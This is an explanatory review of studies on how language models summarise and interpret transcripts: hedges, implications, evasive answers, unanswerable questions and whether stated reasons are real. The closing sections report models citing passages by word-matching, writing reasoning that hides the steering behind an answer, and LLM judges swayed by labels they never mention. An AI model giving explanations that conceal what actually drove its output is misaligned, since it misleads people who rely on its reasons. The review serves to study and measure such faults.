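The researchers also counted two kinds of hedge. Conversational hedges included the Japanese equivalents of "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder". Formal hedges included "probably" and "it is considered that". The table shows how their share of all words changed from the full transcript.

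| Version of the transcript | Fake videos judged real (of 64) | Real videos judged fake (of 10) | Conversational hedges | Formal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 | | |
| Summary | 32 | 2 | Fell | Rose |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 | Fell | No clear change |
| Selected sentences | 9 | 4 | No clear change | No clear change |

The model missed one fake video when it had the full transcripts, but half of them when it had summaries. Part of this difference reflects a general shift towards answering "real". With full transcripts, the model called 69 of the 74 videos fake, including most of the real ones. The shift doesn't explain the whole difference, because a measure that accounts for the unequal numbers of real and fake videos also fell, from 0.52 with full transcripts to 0.21 with summaries (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

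The summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges and slightly more formal ones, so hedging fell overall. Words expressing certainty also became less common, as did words about emotions, time and other people. Wake and colleagues therefore found it too simple to say that the summaries made misleading speakers more believable by making them sound surer. Technical and institutional terms took up a larger share of the text in both the summaries and the retrieved passages. The researchers suggest that the result read more like an authoritative explanation than like someone talking.

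The selected sentences are further evidence that lost hedges are not the whole cause. Their hedging hardly changed, yet the model still judged nine fake videos to be real. In a check of eight videos, the selection captured only 23% of the medically relevant sentences, so missing content is a likely reason. A more direct test would be to put the hedges back into the summaries and see whether the model then catches more fake videos, but nobody did this.

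The hedge counts also don't measure how often the summaries distorted particular claims. A conversational hedge can disappear because the model made a doubtful claim sound certain, left the claim out, or removed a "kind of" that the speaker used out of habit. Only the first is certainty distortion. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to match each claim in the summary with the speaker's remark, as Belem and colleagues did with written text.

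### What models infer from hedges

Keeping a hedge can also cause problems if a later reader mistakes politeness for doubt. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated job interviews in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*. They prepared two answers to each of 100 interview questions, one confident and one with hedges such as "I think" and "it seems". They checked by hand that both gave the same information and tried to hedge without suggesting a lack of knowledge. Seven language models then rated the answers on a five-point scale and decided whether each candidate should advance.

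Confident answers averaged 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610, about 20% lower. All seven models rated the hedged answers lower. The difference also appeared in the models' comments. Llama 70B credited candidates with at least a basic technical understanding in seven of 11 confident interviews but only two of 11 hedged ones.

A lower score for communication alone would not be surprising, since an employer might reasonably prefer a candidate who sounds sure. A lower score for technical understanding is harder to justify when the technical content is the same. Kharchenko and colleagues also cite research suggesting that hedging often reflects learned habits rather than uncertainty. In one study of job interviews, women used slightly more hedges than men (22.1 per 1,000 words, compared with 20.3).

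The study used written answers and tested ratings, not summaries, and most of the models were smaller than the leading ones of the time. But a company could use one model to summarise interviews and another to rank the candidates from the summaries. If the summaries kept every "I think", the ranking model might mark down polite candidates, but if they left out every one, it could not distinguish a candidate who knew the answer from one who was guessing.

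#### Hedging and disagreement among traders

In financial transcripts, hedges may provide useful information. Central bankers choose their words carefully because traders react to them, and a lost qualification can affect an investment decision. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2026) studied transcripts of 293 European Central Bank (ECB) press conferences, including the questions and answers, to predict how far market interest rates would swing the next day. He used the size of the swing as a measure of how much traders disagreed about what they had heard.

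One measure was the share of hedging words, such as "may" and "possibly", in each transcript. It had a weak correlation with the next day's swings in interest rates, of between 0.16 and 0.22 depending on the length of the loans. For another measure, a Gemini model read each transcript and forecast interest rates as 30 simulated traders with different attitudes to risk and ways of reading the news. The spread of these forecasts had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.53 with the actual swings.

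Hedging was linked to disagreement, but simulated interpretation of the whole transcript was a better guide to it. That makes sense, because a "may" about the next interest rate decision matters much more to traders than a "may" in a passing remark. Collodel also points out that a clearly worded statement can still be interpreted in different ways.

Gemini's training data may have included accounts of how markets reacted, which could have helped the simulated traders, but the correlation was still 0.43 for ten conferences held after that data ended. The model might also have predicted larger swings because a transcript described an economic crisis, regardless of its wording. Collodel did not test summaries, but his results suggest that counting hedges in a summary of an ECB press conference would be a poor way to check whether it preserved the bank's uncertainty.

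### Questions for checking certainty

A more promising check is to ask specific questions about each claim. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Six of them concern certainty. In simpler words, they ask whether the summary:

- presents a tentative claim as definite
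- adds confident words, such as "proves" or "exactly", that the source doesn't justify
- changes how likely something sounds, for example from "possible" to "likely"
- leaves out hedges such as "may" or "suggests"
- keeps each claim attributed to the person or evidence it came from
- turns a hypothesis or early finding into an established fact

An LLM judge answers each question with a score from 1 to 10. The method averages the scores within each group of questions, and a small classifier trained on human verdicts turns the averages into a final decision. On news summaries in eight languages, the method had an average accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 70.1% when the same judge gave a verdict directly. The researchers did not report how well the six certainty questions worked on their own. Averaging could hide a single serious change.

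The summary "The quote is 40,000" should fail the first and fourth questions because it drops Ana's hedges and makes her guess sound definite. It also fails the fifth because it doesn't name Ana as the source. But most of the questions test only for claims that became too certain, so a summary that made the confirmed date of the 19th sound tentative could pass nearly all of them.

Spoken transcripts also raise two questions that are not on the list: whether the hedge expressed doubt or politeness, and whether anyone resolved the doubt later. If Ana had found the written quote before the meeting ended and read out "forty-one thousand two hundred", a summary that still gave the figure as "about 40,000, unconfirmed" would report a doubt she no longer had.

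## Claims that are implied, avoided or never made

When the chair asked whether Ben's team had enough staff, Ana replied that they had been under a lot of pressure. Many listeners would have taken this to mean that the team was short of people. The summary lists staffing as confirmed, but nobody in the meeting confirmed it, whereas the wrong launch date at least came from something Ben said.

An unstated claim is one that nobody stated but that a listener may infer from what people said or avoided saying. This table gives invented examples of four situations that can look alike in a summary.

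| Case | Example | What a summary can report |
|---|---|---|
| Implication: a remark suggests something in its context | "Can we have the big room?" "Sales are in there all week." | The big room appears to be taken. |
| Presupposition: a remark takes something for granted | "When do the two new hires start?" | The chair asked when two new hires start. |
| Non-answer: a reply avoids the question | "Will the printer deliver on time?" "We've used them for years." | Asked about delivery, Ben said the company had used the printer for years. |
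| Absence: nobody raises the matter | Nobody mentions insurance. | Nothing, or "insurance did not come up" if the reader needs to know. |

Linguists call the first case conversational implicature, which *Implicature in Interaction* (2025) describes as meaning that people must infer from context, shared assumptions and the norms of conversation. A speaker can cancel an implication without contradiction by adding, for example, "but they'll swap with us". A presupposition is harder to cancel. Even a negative sentence such as "The two new hires haven't started" presupposes that the company hired two people. If nobody objects, a summary may record the hires as a fact, even though the chair could have been mistaken.

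A model can miss an inference that listeners would draw, or make one that the words don't support. For example, Ana might be asked whether Ben's team has enough staff and reply that it has been under a lot of pressure. The summary "Staffing is confirmed" makes both errors, because Ana probably meant the opposite. "Ben's team is understaffed" goes too far the other way, since the team may have been busy but coping. "Ana avoided the question" assumes a motive, when she may have thought she was answering it. "Staffing did not come up" is wrong because someone asked about it. The safest summary reports only the question and her reply.

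### Missing an implication and overstating one

Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, tested whether models accept what a remark implies. Of their 271 examples, 96 came from transcripts of real phone calls. In 46 of these, a speaker said "some", which implies "not all", and the leading models did about as well as people. The other 50 depended more on context. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family golfs near home. The models had to label each implied statement true or false. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 60% of the 50 implied statements, while people's average ratings favoured 78%. The other leading models in the comparison, including GPT-5.4, accepted fewer than half.

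"True" was always the correct answer, so a model that gave it only when the evidence was explicit would have scored close to zero. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect caution rather than a failure to detect the implication. The human figure also averages several people's ratings of each example, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

The researchers then added a remark that cancelled or weakened the implication. The golfer, for example, goes on to say, "Unfortunately the house is taking up time." A model passed if it had accepted the implication and then became less confident in it. The best model passed on 40% of the same 50 examples, and people passed on 72%. If Ana had added that two more people were joining on Monday, a summary that still hinted at a shortage would have failed to take her remark into account.

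Models can also read too much into a remark. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) gave models a question, a short description of the situation and five possible meanings. In one example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren found that models often put too much weight on one detail, here the word "confidently", or assumed ill will.

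On 400 difficult examples, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, while people scored 88%. The way the examples were selected widened that gap. The researchers kept only examples on which at least four of five people agreed, and chose the difficult ones partly because models disagreed with people about them.

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) found the same kind of overreach in summaries, which neither test involved. GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarised short everyday dialogues, some spoken and some written as chat messages. In one, Greg calls Betsy "honey" and they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4 referred to Johnny as "their son", which is likely, but neither of them says so.

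Circumstantial inference is a plausible guess that the conversation suggests but does not state. It accounted for about 38% of the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and one other model, but only 1% of those in summaries by BART, an older and smaller summarising model. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency of some kind. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these rates are dated, but the definition is still useful because it separates plausible guesses from inventions with no basis in the conversation.

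### When a sentence depends on earlier turns

Readers of a transcript sometimes have to infer what a speaker means. In a verbatim transcript from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, a member says "Yes, I'm fine with your proposal." *OP-FED* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025) reports that a reader has to go back ten turns and 19 sentences to learn that the proposal was to raise rates by a quarter of a percentage point. Without those turns, the reader can tell that the member agrees, but not whether the member wants rates to go up or down.

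Kanganis and Keith first labelled 200 randomly chosen sentences from the transcripts. They estimated that 65% of sentences needed outside context for a reader to tell the speaker's stance. That estimate seems to rest on few cases, because they assessed stance only when a sentence gave an opinion on monetary policy, and just 27 did.

Three economics students labelled the 1,044 sentences in the finished dataset. Models then had to decide whether each speaker supported tightening monetary policy, opposed it or was neutral. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly classified 61% of the 159 sentences with a clear label, barely better than the 59% it would have scored by always choosing the most common answer. GPT-5 scored 47%. Individual students scored between 79% and 89%, although the answer key was a majority vote that included their own labels.

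The models were also poor at identifying when a sentence needed more context. About 85% of the sentences tested needed it, but the four models mostly classified them as clear on their own and were right only 15% to 29% of the time. That would be a serious weakness in software that summarises a meeting in chunks. If a cut fell between a proposal and the reply "I'm fine with your proposal", the model might not flag that the proposal was missing.

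Context can matter for facts as well as opinions. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that people often build up a claim over several turns, with different speakers supplying different parts. In a small test on spoken dialogues, a model that judged whether claims were true scored 0.71 with the whole dialogue and 0.68 with only the preceding 15 seconds. Shuffling the other turns lowered both scores slightly.

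### Measuring evasive answers on earnings calls

On an earnings call, company managers present their results and take questions from financial analysts. A summary that turns an evasive reply into an answer could mislead investors. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, sorted replies into three levels:

- **Direct:** the reply fully addresses the core of the question, for example with a figure, a clear yes or no, or an explanation.
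- **Intermediate:** the reply gives related information but sidesteps what the analyst asked.
- **Fully evasive:** the manager ignores the question, refuses to answer or talks about something else.

The researchers first tried five levels, but people agreed too rarely on which one applied. Under the three-level scheme, Ana's reply would probably count as intermediate.

The dataset started as 22.7 million question-and-answer pairs from 1.38 million call transcripts. Removing pairs with inaudible passages, very short answers, or fewer than 500 characters in total left 11.27 million. The length rule excludes brief exchanges like the one between Ana and the chair. The remaining calls date from 2002 to 2022.

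Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each labelled a sample of the pairs. They disagreed on 16% of them, and those two models and GPT-5.2 then voted on which label was better. Their voting patterns on the disputed replies differed, with Claude choosing "direct" 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 choosing "intermediate" 57% of the time. The researchers used 84,000 labelled pairs to train Eva-4B, a small model based on Qwen3-4B.

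For the test, a person labelled 1,000 other pairs. A second person labelled 100 of these independently and agreed on 89. Ten of the 11 disagreements involved the intermediate level.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. For each level, F1 combines the share of replies at that level that the model found with the share of its labels for that level that were correct. The overall score is the average of the three levels' scores.

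| Model | Direct | Intermediate | Fully evasive | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva-4B, full training | 82.2 | 80.1 | 92.4 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 91.5 | 84.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.4 | 74.7 | 89.6 | 82.9 |
| Eva-4B, undisputed labels only | 79.4 | 75.0 | 89.7 | 81.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 91.2 | 80.9 |
| Eva-4B, disputes settled by Claude | 77.6 | 73.9 | 90.3 | 80.6 |
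| Qwen3-Coder | 72.1 | 72.4 | 90.0 | 78.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 72.2 | 59.6 | 82.1 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 75.0 | 66.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 66.8 | 53.6 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 7.3 | 33.3 | 62.3 | 34.3 |

The top three scores are too close to rank on 1,000 examples. Every model did best on fully evasive replies, and most did worst on intermediate ones.

Eva-4B's most common mistake, which made up 52% of its errors, was to label a direct reply as intermediate, often because the reply contained a hedge. For example, when an analyst asked whether something was still expected to occur, the manager replied "We do expect it to occur soon." The human label was direct, but Eva-4B treated the vague timing as evasion. The model also labelled an intermediate reply as direct when an analyst asked for a number and the manager gave a detailed explanation without one. About a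 third of the replies that Eva-4B mislabelled were also mislabelled by at least five of the top models, so some of them may be ambiguous.

The test set contains equal numbers of replies at each level of evasiveness, whereas Ma and colleagues cite research that found about 11% of analysts' questions receive non-answers. Real calls would have proportionally fewer evasive replies, so a larger share of a model's warnings would be false alarms.

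#### Implied answers and dodges

A scheme for US presidential interviews has a category for replies that answer by implication, which EvasionBench lacks. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) sets out the scheme's three broad levels and nine specific types. Implicit answers, dodging and deflection are separate types within the "ambivalent" level, while declining to answer and claiming ignorance are types of clear non-reply. The organisers of SemEval's *CLARITY*, a competition to classify politicians' replies, cite research in which politicians gave clear answers to only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews.

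Ana's reply is an implicit answer if she meant "no", or dodging if she wanted to avoid saying so. The words are the same either way, so it isn't surprising that people agree less on the specific types. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports agreement of 0.64 on the three levels and 0.48 on the nine types, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models also do worse on the types. The combination of models in *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) scored 80 out of 100 on the levels and 59 on the types. A summary can therefore be trusted more when it reports that a reply was unclear than when it explains why.

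### Whether the voice reveals what the words leave out

A recording might reveal a speaker's unease when a transcript can't. In *Lie to Me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) compared words and voices on 1,039 earnings calls. They wanted to detect evasive managers but had no human labels for evasion, so they predicted whether the company would notify the US financial regulator within two years that it would file a report late. Companies did so after 212 of the calls.

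For the text, a language model read up to eight exchanges per call and answered 45 yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether the manager gave a number or refused to answer. For the audio, Moshi, a model trained on spoken conversation, processed the call, and a small trained program turned Moshi's internal representation of it into a risk score.

They measured the predictions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen call followed by a late filing gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that wasn't. Suppose two late-filing calls score 0.8 and 0.4, and three others score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The late-filing call scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

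| Basis for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text judgements | 0.553 |
| Length of the call | 0.71 |
| Audio | 0.902 |
| Text and audio combined | 0.897 |

The text judgements were barely better than chance, and adding them to the audio did not improve the main result. Over repeated training runs, however, the combination was steadier and averaged 0.893, compared with 0.847 for audio alone.

The low text score could mean that evasive wording is a poor predictor of late filings, even if the model identified it perfectly. A company may file late because of accounting problems that its managers discussed openly, and an evasive manager's company may file on time. The score therefore doesn't establish that models can detect evasion in speech but not in text.

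The length of the call predicted late filings better than the text did, although length doesn't indicate whether any particular answer was evasive. It may reflect traits of the company, such as its size or how many analysts follow it. The audio could carry similar clues, including recording quality. Chen and Zhang kept each company's calls together when they divided the data, so the program couldn't rely on memorising a company's voices. When they swapped audio between calls, the AUROC fell to 0.483, which shows that the signal was specific to the call. But a swap changes the recording conditions and the type of company as well as the manager's delivery, so it can't show which of these the program used.

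### Answering when the evidence is missing

The clearest form of over-inference is answering a question that the recording doesn't address. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions whose answers the recording stated, implied or did not establish. The last kind included questions with a false presupposition and questions about a detail the speaker never gave.

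The study compared Qwen2-Audio, which processes audio directly, with a cascade in which Whisper transcribed the audio and Qwen2.5-7B answered from the transcript. The table shows the results when the prompt told both systems to say so if the audio lacked the information.

| Speech and system | Unanswerable questions answered anyway | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice, Qwen2-Audio | 17.5% | 61.7% |
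| Synthetic voice, cascade | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Human voices, Qwen2-Audio | 69.8% | 0.7% |
| Human voices, cascade | 67.7% | 11.3% |

The synthetic and human recordings differed in their questions as well as their voices. A model wrote the unanswerable questions for the synthetic recordings, while people wrote those for the human recordings and tried to make them look answerable. The researchers therefore put the same 126 unanswerable questions to both systems with both kinds of voice. The cascade answered 11.1% of them with the synthetic voice and 65.9% with human voices. The researchers attribute the difference to transcription. For example, Whisper turned "Monterey" into "Ontario". Qwen2-Audio's rate did not change significantly.

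For 92% of the unanswerable questions, Qwen2-Audio did the same thing in all ten attempts, usually inventing an answer, so asking again would rarely have exposed the problem.

The recordings were English encyclopedia passages under a minute long, read aloud by people or by a synthetic voice. Both systems were small, and larger models may do better. But reasoning ability alone may not be enough, because *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) cites earlier findings that reasoning models are worse at declining unanswerable questions. A summary template could press a model to give an answer, as a question does. If the template has a heading for staffing, the model may fill it in even if no one settled the matter.

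#### Predicting a person's choices from an interview

A longer transcript doesn't always contain the evidence a model needs. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults about their lives and values for about an hour each. The participants typed their answers, so the transcripts don't record speech. The participants then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

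GPT-5 scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Always choosing the other participants' most common answer scored 40.7%. The model's follow-up questions did make it better at guessing people's self-reported personality type. But knowing that someone values loyalty, for example, isn't enough to tell whether they would report a friend.

The researchers had another model examine why 453 predictions were wrong. In 85% of cases, it found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In 31 other cases, GPT-5 had cited relevant evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion, often assuming that the person would follow rules, keep the peace or honour every obligation. No human checked these classifications, though a second model largely agreed with them.

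In a separate check, a model read each transcript without access to the person's answers, to avoid hindsight. It found related evidence for 52% of the multiple-choice dilemmas. The option this evidence favoured matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the most common answer matched 48% of the time. So a passage can be relevant to a claim, and even be quoted in support of it, without being good evidence for it. A summary of a job interview could make the same mistake if it used a candidate's general remarks about teamwork to predict how they would handle a particular conflict.

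### Reporting the words or interpreting them

One policy is to report only what people said. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* includes a checking step in which the model is instructed to flag "any unsupported assumptions, inferences, or exaggerations". Readers can then trace each claim to the transcript, and nobody has to answer for a remark they never made. This matters most when a wrong guess could do harm. Ferracane and colleagues contrast guessing that two speakers are related with inferring from a discussion of blood sugar that a patient has diabetes.

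A summary can also be too literal. "A member was fine with the proposal" is faithful to the Federal Reserve transcript but useless if the summary doesn't describe the proposal. Literal reporting is a worse problem with sarcasm, because it can reverse the meaning. In one of Ferracane and colleagues' dialogues, Alyssa mocked the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem by saying that "the best part is that she acts like she nailed it", and the summary reported that Alyssa liked the performance.

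Refusing to infer also loses correct answers. In Nesterenko and colleagues' test with a synthetic voice, the cascade was told to use only the audio and to say when it lacked the information. This cut the share of unanswerable questions it answered from 62.5% to 2.5%, but also lowered its accuracy on questions whose answers the recording implied, from 93% to 83%. There were only 30 such questions, so it lost three correct answers, which seems a good trade. The same instruction made Qwen2-Audio refuse most of the questions it should have answered.

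Interpretation can help because people rely on being understood without spelling everything out. Someone who was in the room would tell an absent colleague that staffing sounded like a problem, and the colleague would benefit from knowing. But a reader of the summary can't tell the model's guess from Ana's words, and Ana has no chance to correct the guess before people act on it.

The two policies conflict less if a summary handles each kind of inference differently. It should spell out references such as "your proposal", because the transcript shows what they refer to. It can report a likely implication if it labels it as one, and it should leave out motives. When someone doesn't answer a question, giving both the question and the reply lets readers judge for themselves, but it takes space. The safe version of Ana's reply is 17 words long. At the compression ratio of QMSum's human-written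 summaries, the summary of the whole hour-long meeting would be 67 words, so this reply would take up a quarter of it.

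## When a model's explanation is not the reason for its answer

A reader who doubts a model's interpretation of a transcript can ask for its evidence. In an invented example, a model reads the transcript of a furniture company's earnings call and labels the call pessimistic. It quotes the manager's remark that "we've paused hiring until the autumn" as its reason. The quote raises three separate questions.

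| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Existence: did the manager say this? | Search the transcript |
| Support: does the remark justify the label? | Read it in context |
| Influence: did the remark lead the model to choose the label? | Change the remark and run the model again |

Explanation faithfulness is the degree to which a model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer, so only influence concerns it. Existence and support belong to source faithfulness, because they are checked by comparing the output with the transcript. The hiring remark could be real and relevant even if the model chose the label because the analysts' questions sounded worried.

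A real and relevant quote may be enough for someone checking a single label. Whether the quote influenced the label matters more to someone who wants to predict how the model will label the next call. If the model reacts to worried analysts, it may label a call pessimistic even when the manager is confident.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make the same distinction for citations. They call it post-rationalisation when a model cites a source that fits what it was already going to say. Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, describes two faults that can occur in the same explanation. An explanation is incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, such as the analysts' questions, and unsound if it cites something that had no influence.

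### Key phrases that nobody said

Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Listening Between the Lines*, found that some of the phrases a model quoted to support its answers were not in the passage. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small model, passages from podcast transcripts, each 250 tokens long, or about a minute of talk. The model had to choose which of six frames, such as health, legal or moral, the passage applied to its subject, and list the key phrases in the passage that indicated that frame. An expert reviewed 600 of the answers, 100 for each frame.

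In one passage, a speaker describes an agreement among several groups on 25 crops that people have turned away from. The model labelled the passage legal and listed "law", "regulation" and "court", none of which appears in the passage. Gupta and colleagues attribute such errors partly to what the model already associated with each frame. The prompt may also have contributed, since it defined the legal frame in terms of "laws, regulations, court decisions". In other answers, the model listed "phrase1" and "phrase2", copied from the prompt's example of the output format.

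Some key phrases appeared in the transcript but did not support the label. The model labelled one passage as security and listed "aircraft" and "war birds" as key phrases, but the speaker was describing the pleasure of flying an old warplane. Accuracy ranged from 32% for the legal frame to 76% for the social one. The researchers did not report how many key phrases the model had invented.

A word search would catch "court", though it would also flag harmless changes, such as "looking forward" where the speaker said "look forward". It would not show whether a word influenced the model's answer. The words "war birds" may have led the model to choose security, in which case citing them would be a faithful explanation of a bad decision. Gupta and colleagues did not delete the words to test this.

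### Steps close to the conclusion

An explanation can also be true but tell the reader little. In *ProofTeller*, Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues (2025) gave nine models formal logical proofs and asked which steps contributed most to the conclusion. One proof goes from a damaged rotor to a warning of drone damage, then to a general warning, and finally to the conclusion that the drone is at warning level 5. The human annotators picked steps about the damage, but several models picked the steps that turned a warning into a level 5 warning.

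The researchers measured how far each chosen step was from the conclusion, as a share of the greatest distance in that proof. A step two links away in a proof with a maximum distance of eight scores 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. People's choices averaged about 0.4 and ranged widely, while most models consistently chose steps closer to the conclusion. A similarly close explanation for the furniture call would be that it is pessimistic because the manager's outlook was negative, which nearly restates the label.

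*ProofTeller* doesn't measure explanation faithfulness, because it tests models on proofs that a program supplied, not on explanations of their own answers. The proofs began with their conclusions, so the pattern that the title calls recency bias was a preference for steps near the start of the text. This makes it different from the position effects found in summaries.

It is less certain whether the choice of steps made the explanations worse, because there was no matching set of cases with better-chosen steps. An expert rated messages to a drone pilot in 20 cases where a model had chosen steps near the conclusion. The four models' average ratings ranged from 2.5 to 4.2 out of 5, and the weaker messages often gave the warning level but omitted a cause.

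In a 2026 follow-up, Jobanputra and colleagues compared messages based on full proofs with messages based only on the proofs' starting facts and rules. Annotators preferred the full-proof messages in 82.5% of the drone cases but only 17.5% of the biology cases, so basing a message on the full proof does not always produce a better explanation.

### Deleting the quoted remark

The most direct test of influence is to remove the stated reason. For the furniture call, it would work like this:

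1. Run the model on the full transcript several times and record its labels.
2. Delete the hiring remark and run the model the same number of times.
3. Restore the remark, delete an unrelated one of similar length, and run it again.
4. Compare how often the label changes.

The repeated runs and the unrelated deletion are needed because a model can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that faithfulness tests should allow for this variation instead of treating a single run as definitive.

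The hiring remark may have influenced the model's label even if the model still labels the call pessimistic every time after the remark is removed. The manager also said that "orders have been soft since March" and "I wouldn't bank on a recovery this year", which could lead the model to the same label. The table compares two ways the model might have reached its label.

| Version of the call | Any gloomy remark by the manager is enough | The analysts' worried questions decide |
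|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| Hiring remark deleted | Pessimistic | Pessimistic |
| All three gloomy remarks deleted | Neutral | Pessimistic |
| Hiring remark kept, other two remarks and worried questions deleted | Pessimistic | Neutral |

Deleting only the hiring remark gives the same result in both columns, so that test is inconclusive. The last two rows distinguish between the explanations. In the middle column, the three remarks together determine the label, but the model doesn't need any particular one. In that case, whether the hiring remark was "the reason" depends partly on definition, because the remark was enough to produce the label but not necessary for it.

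This problem is probably common in speech because speakers repeat themselves. A manager may make a point in the opening statement and then repeat it to two analysts in different words.

*ContextCite* (2024), which estimates each sentence's influence by deleting random combinations of sentences, has the same weakness. The paper suggests that when many sources contain the same information, the response may change only if all of them are removed. It also notes that deleting a sentence can change the meaning of the next one. If a sentence about Charlie is deleted, a "he" that referred to Charlie may seem to refer to John. Conversation has many such links, so deleting an analyst's question could make the manager's "yes, unfortunately" seem to answer the previous question.

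Measuring the drop in the answer's probability is more sensitive than checking whether the label changes, but it can also miss the influence of redundant information. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether such drops reveal where a model got a claim. Across six models, deleting one source at a time gave an AUROC of 0.541 to 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ContextCite* scored 0.507 on one of the models. The paper attributes these results to the model often being able to produce the same claim from another source or from memory.

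Benchmarks may also leave out the cases where this matters. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a procedure that covers up parts of a page, finds the part that most affects the answer, and discards ambiguous questions. The procedure kept 68% of the questions whose answer appeared once, but 37% of the 30 questions whose answer also appeared elsewhere. That second sample is small, and the test used documents rather than speech, but a benchmark built this way would contain too few repeated facts to represent a conversation.

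### Planting words in another passage

Researchers can also leave the cited passage alone and add bait elsewhere. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, did this with a method from Wallat and colleagues:

1. The model answers a question from five short passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences into a passage that it did not cite.
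3. The model answers again, and they check whether the citation has moved.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. Researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article was still available.

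The citation moved in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on web pages. These citations evidently followed matching words. The test can't show that the citations that stayed in place were faithful, because a citation may stay even if the cited passage didn't influence the answer. Three versions of the model that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

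Khan and Bhuyan also show that the test can mislead without a control. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because they chose passages this way, the model had cited them every time without the planted words. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of the new answers, which would look like a very high failure rate without that comparison. Wallat and colleagues used an earlier version of the test, without this control, when they reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

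Speakers often repeat one another's words. A model that cites by matching words could therefore cite the analyst who asked about a hiring freeze instead of the manager who confirmed it. The same planting test would work on a transcript, with the four words added to another speaker's turn.

### Influences that explanations leave out

Deletion and planting start from a reason the model gave. To find a reason it left out, researchers add something that should not affect the answer, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition.

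*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) describes an early demonstration by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, in which models that had been steered towards an answer wrote step-by-step reasoning that justified it without revealing the steering.

*The Silent Judge* applies the idea to LLM judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped them. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it carried the newer date and 42% when it carried the older one, a shift of 30 percentage points. Gemini's shift was 16 points. Neither judge ever mentioned a label, and both gave reasons such as clarity and completeness.

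A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges with more kinds of label. Despite the paper's title, two of the judges often mentioned the labels. The table gives some contrasting results.

| Judge | Invented label | Texts | Shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Date | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Date | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
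| Qwen3 235B | Date | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's education | Stories | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B | Author's ethnicity | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

Mentioning a label did not stop it from influencing the judge. The last row suggests the opposite fault, in which a judge mentions a label that hardly affects its choices. However, the shift is a net figure, so choices that moved towards a label could have been cancelled out by a similar number that moved away from it.

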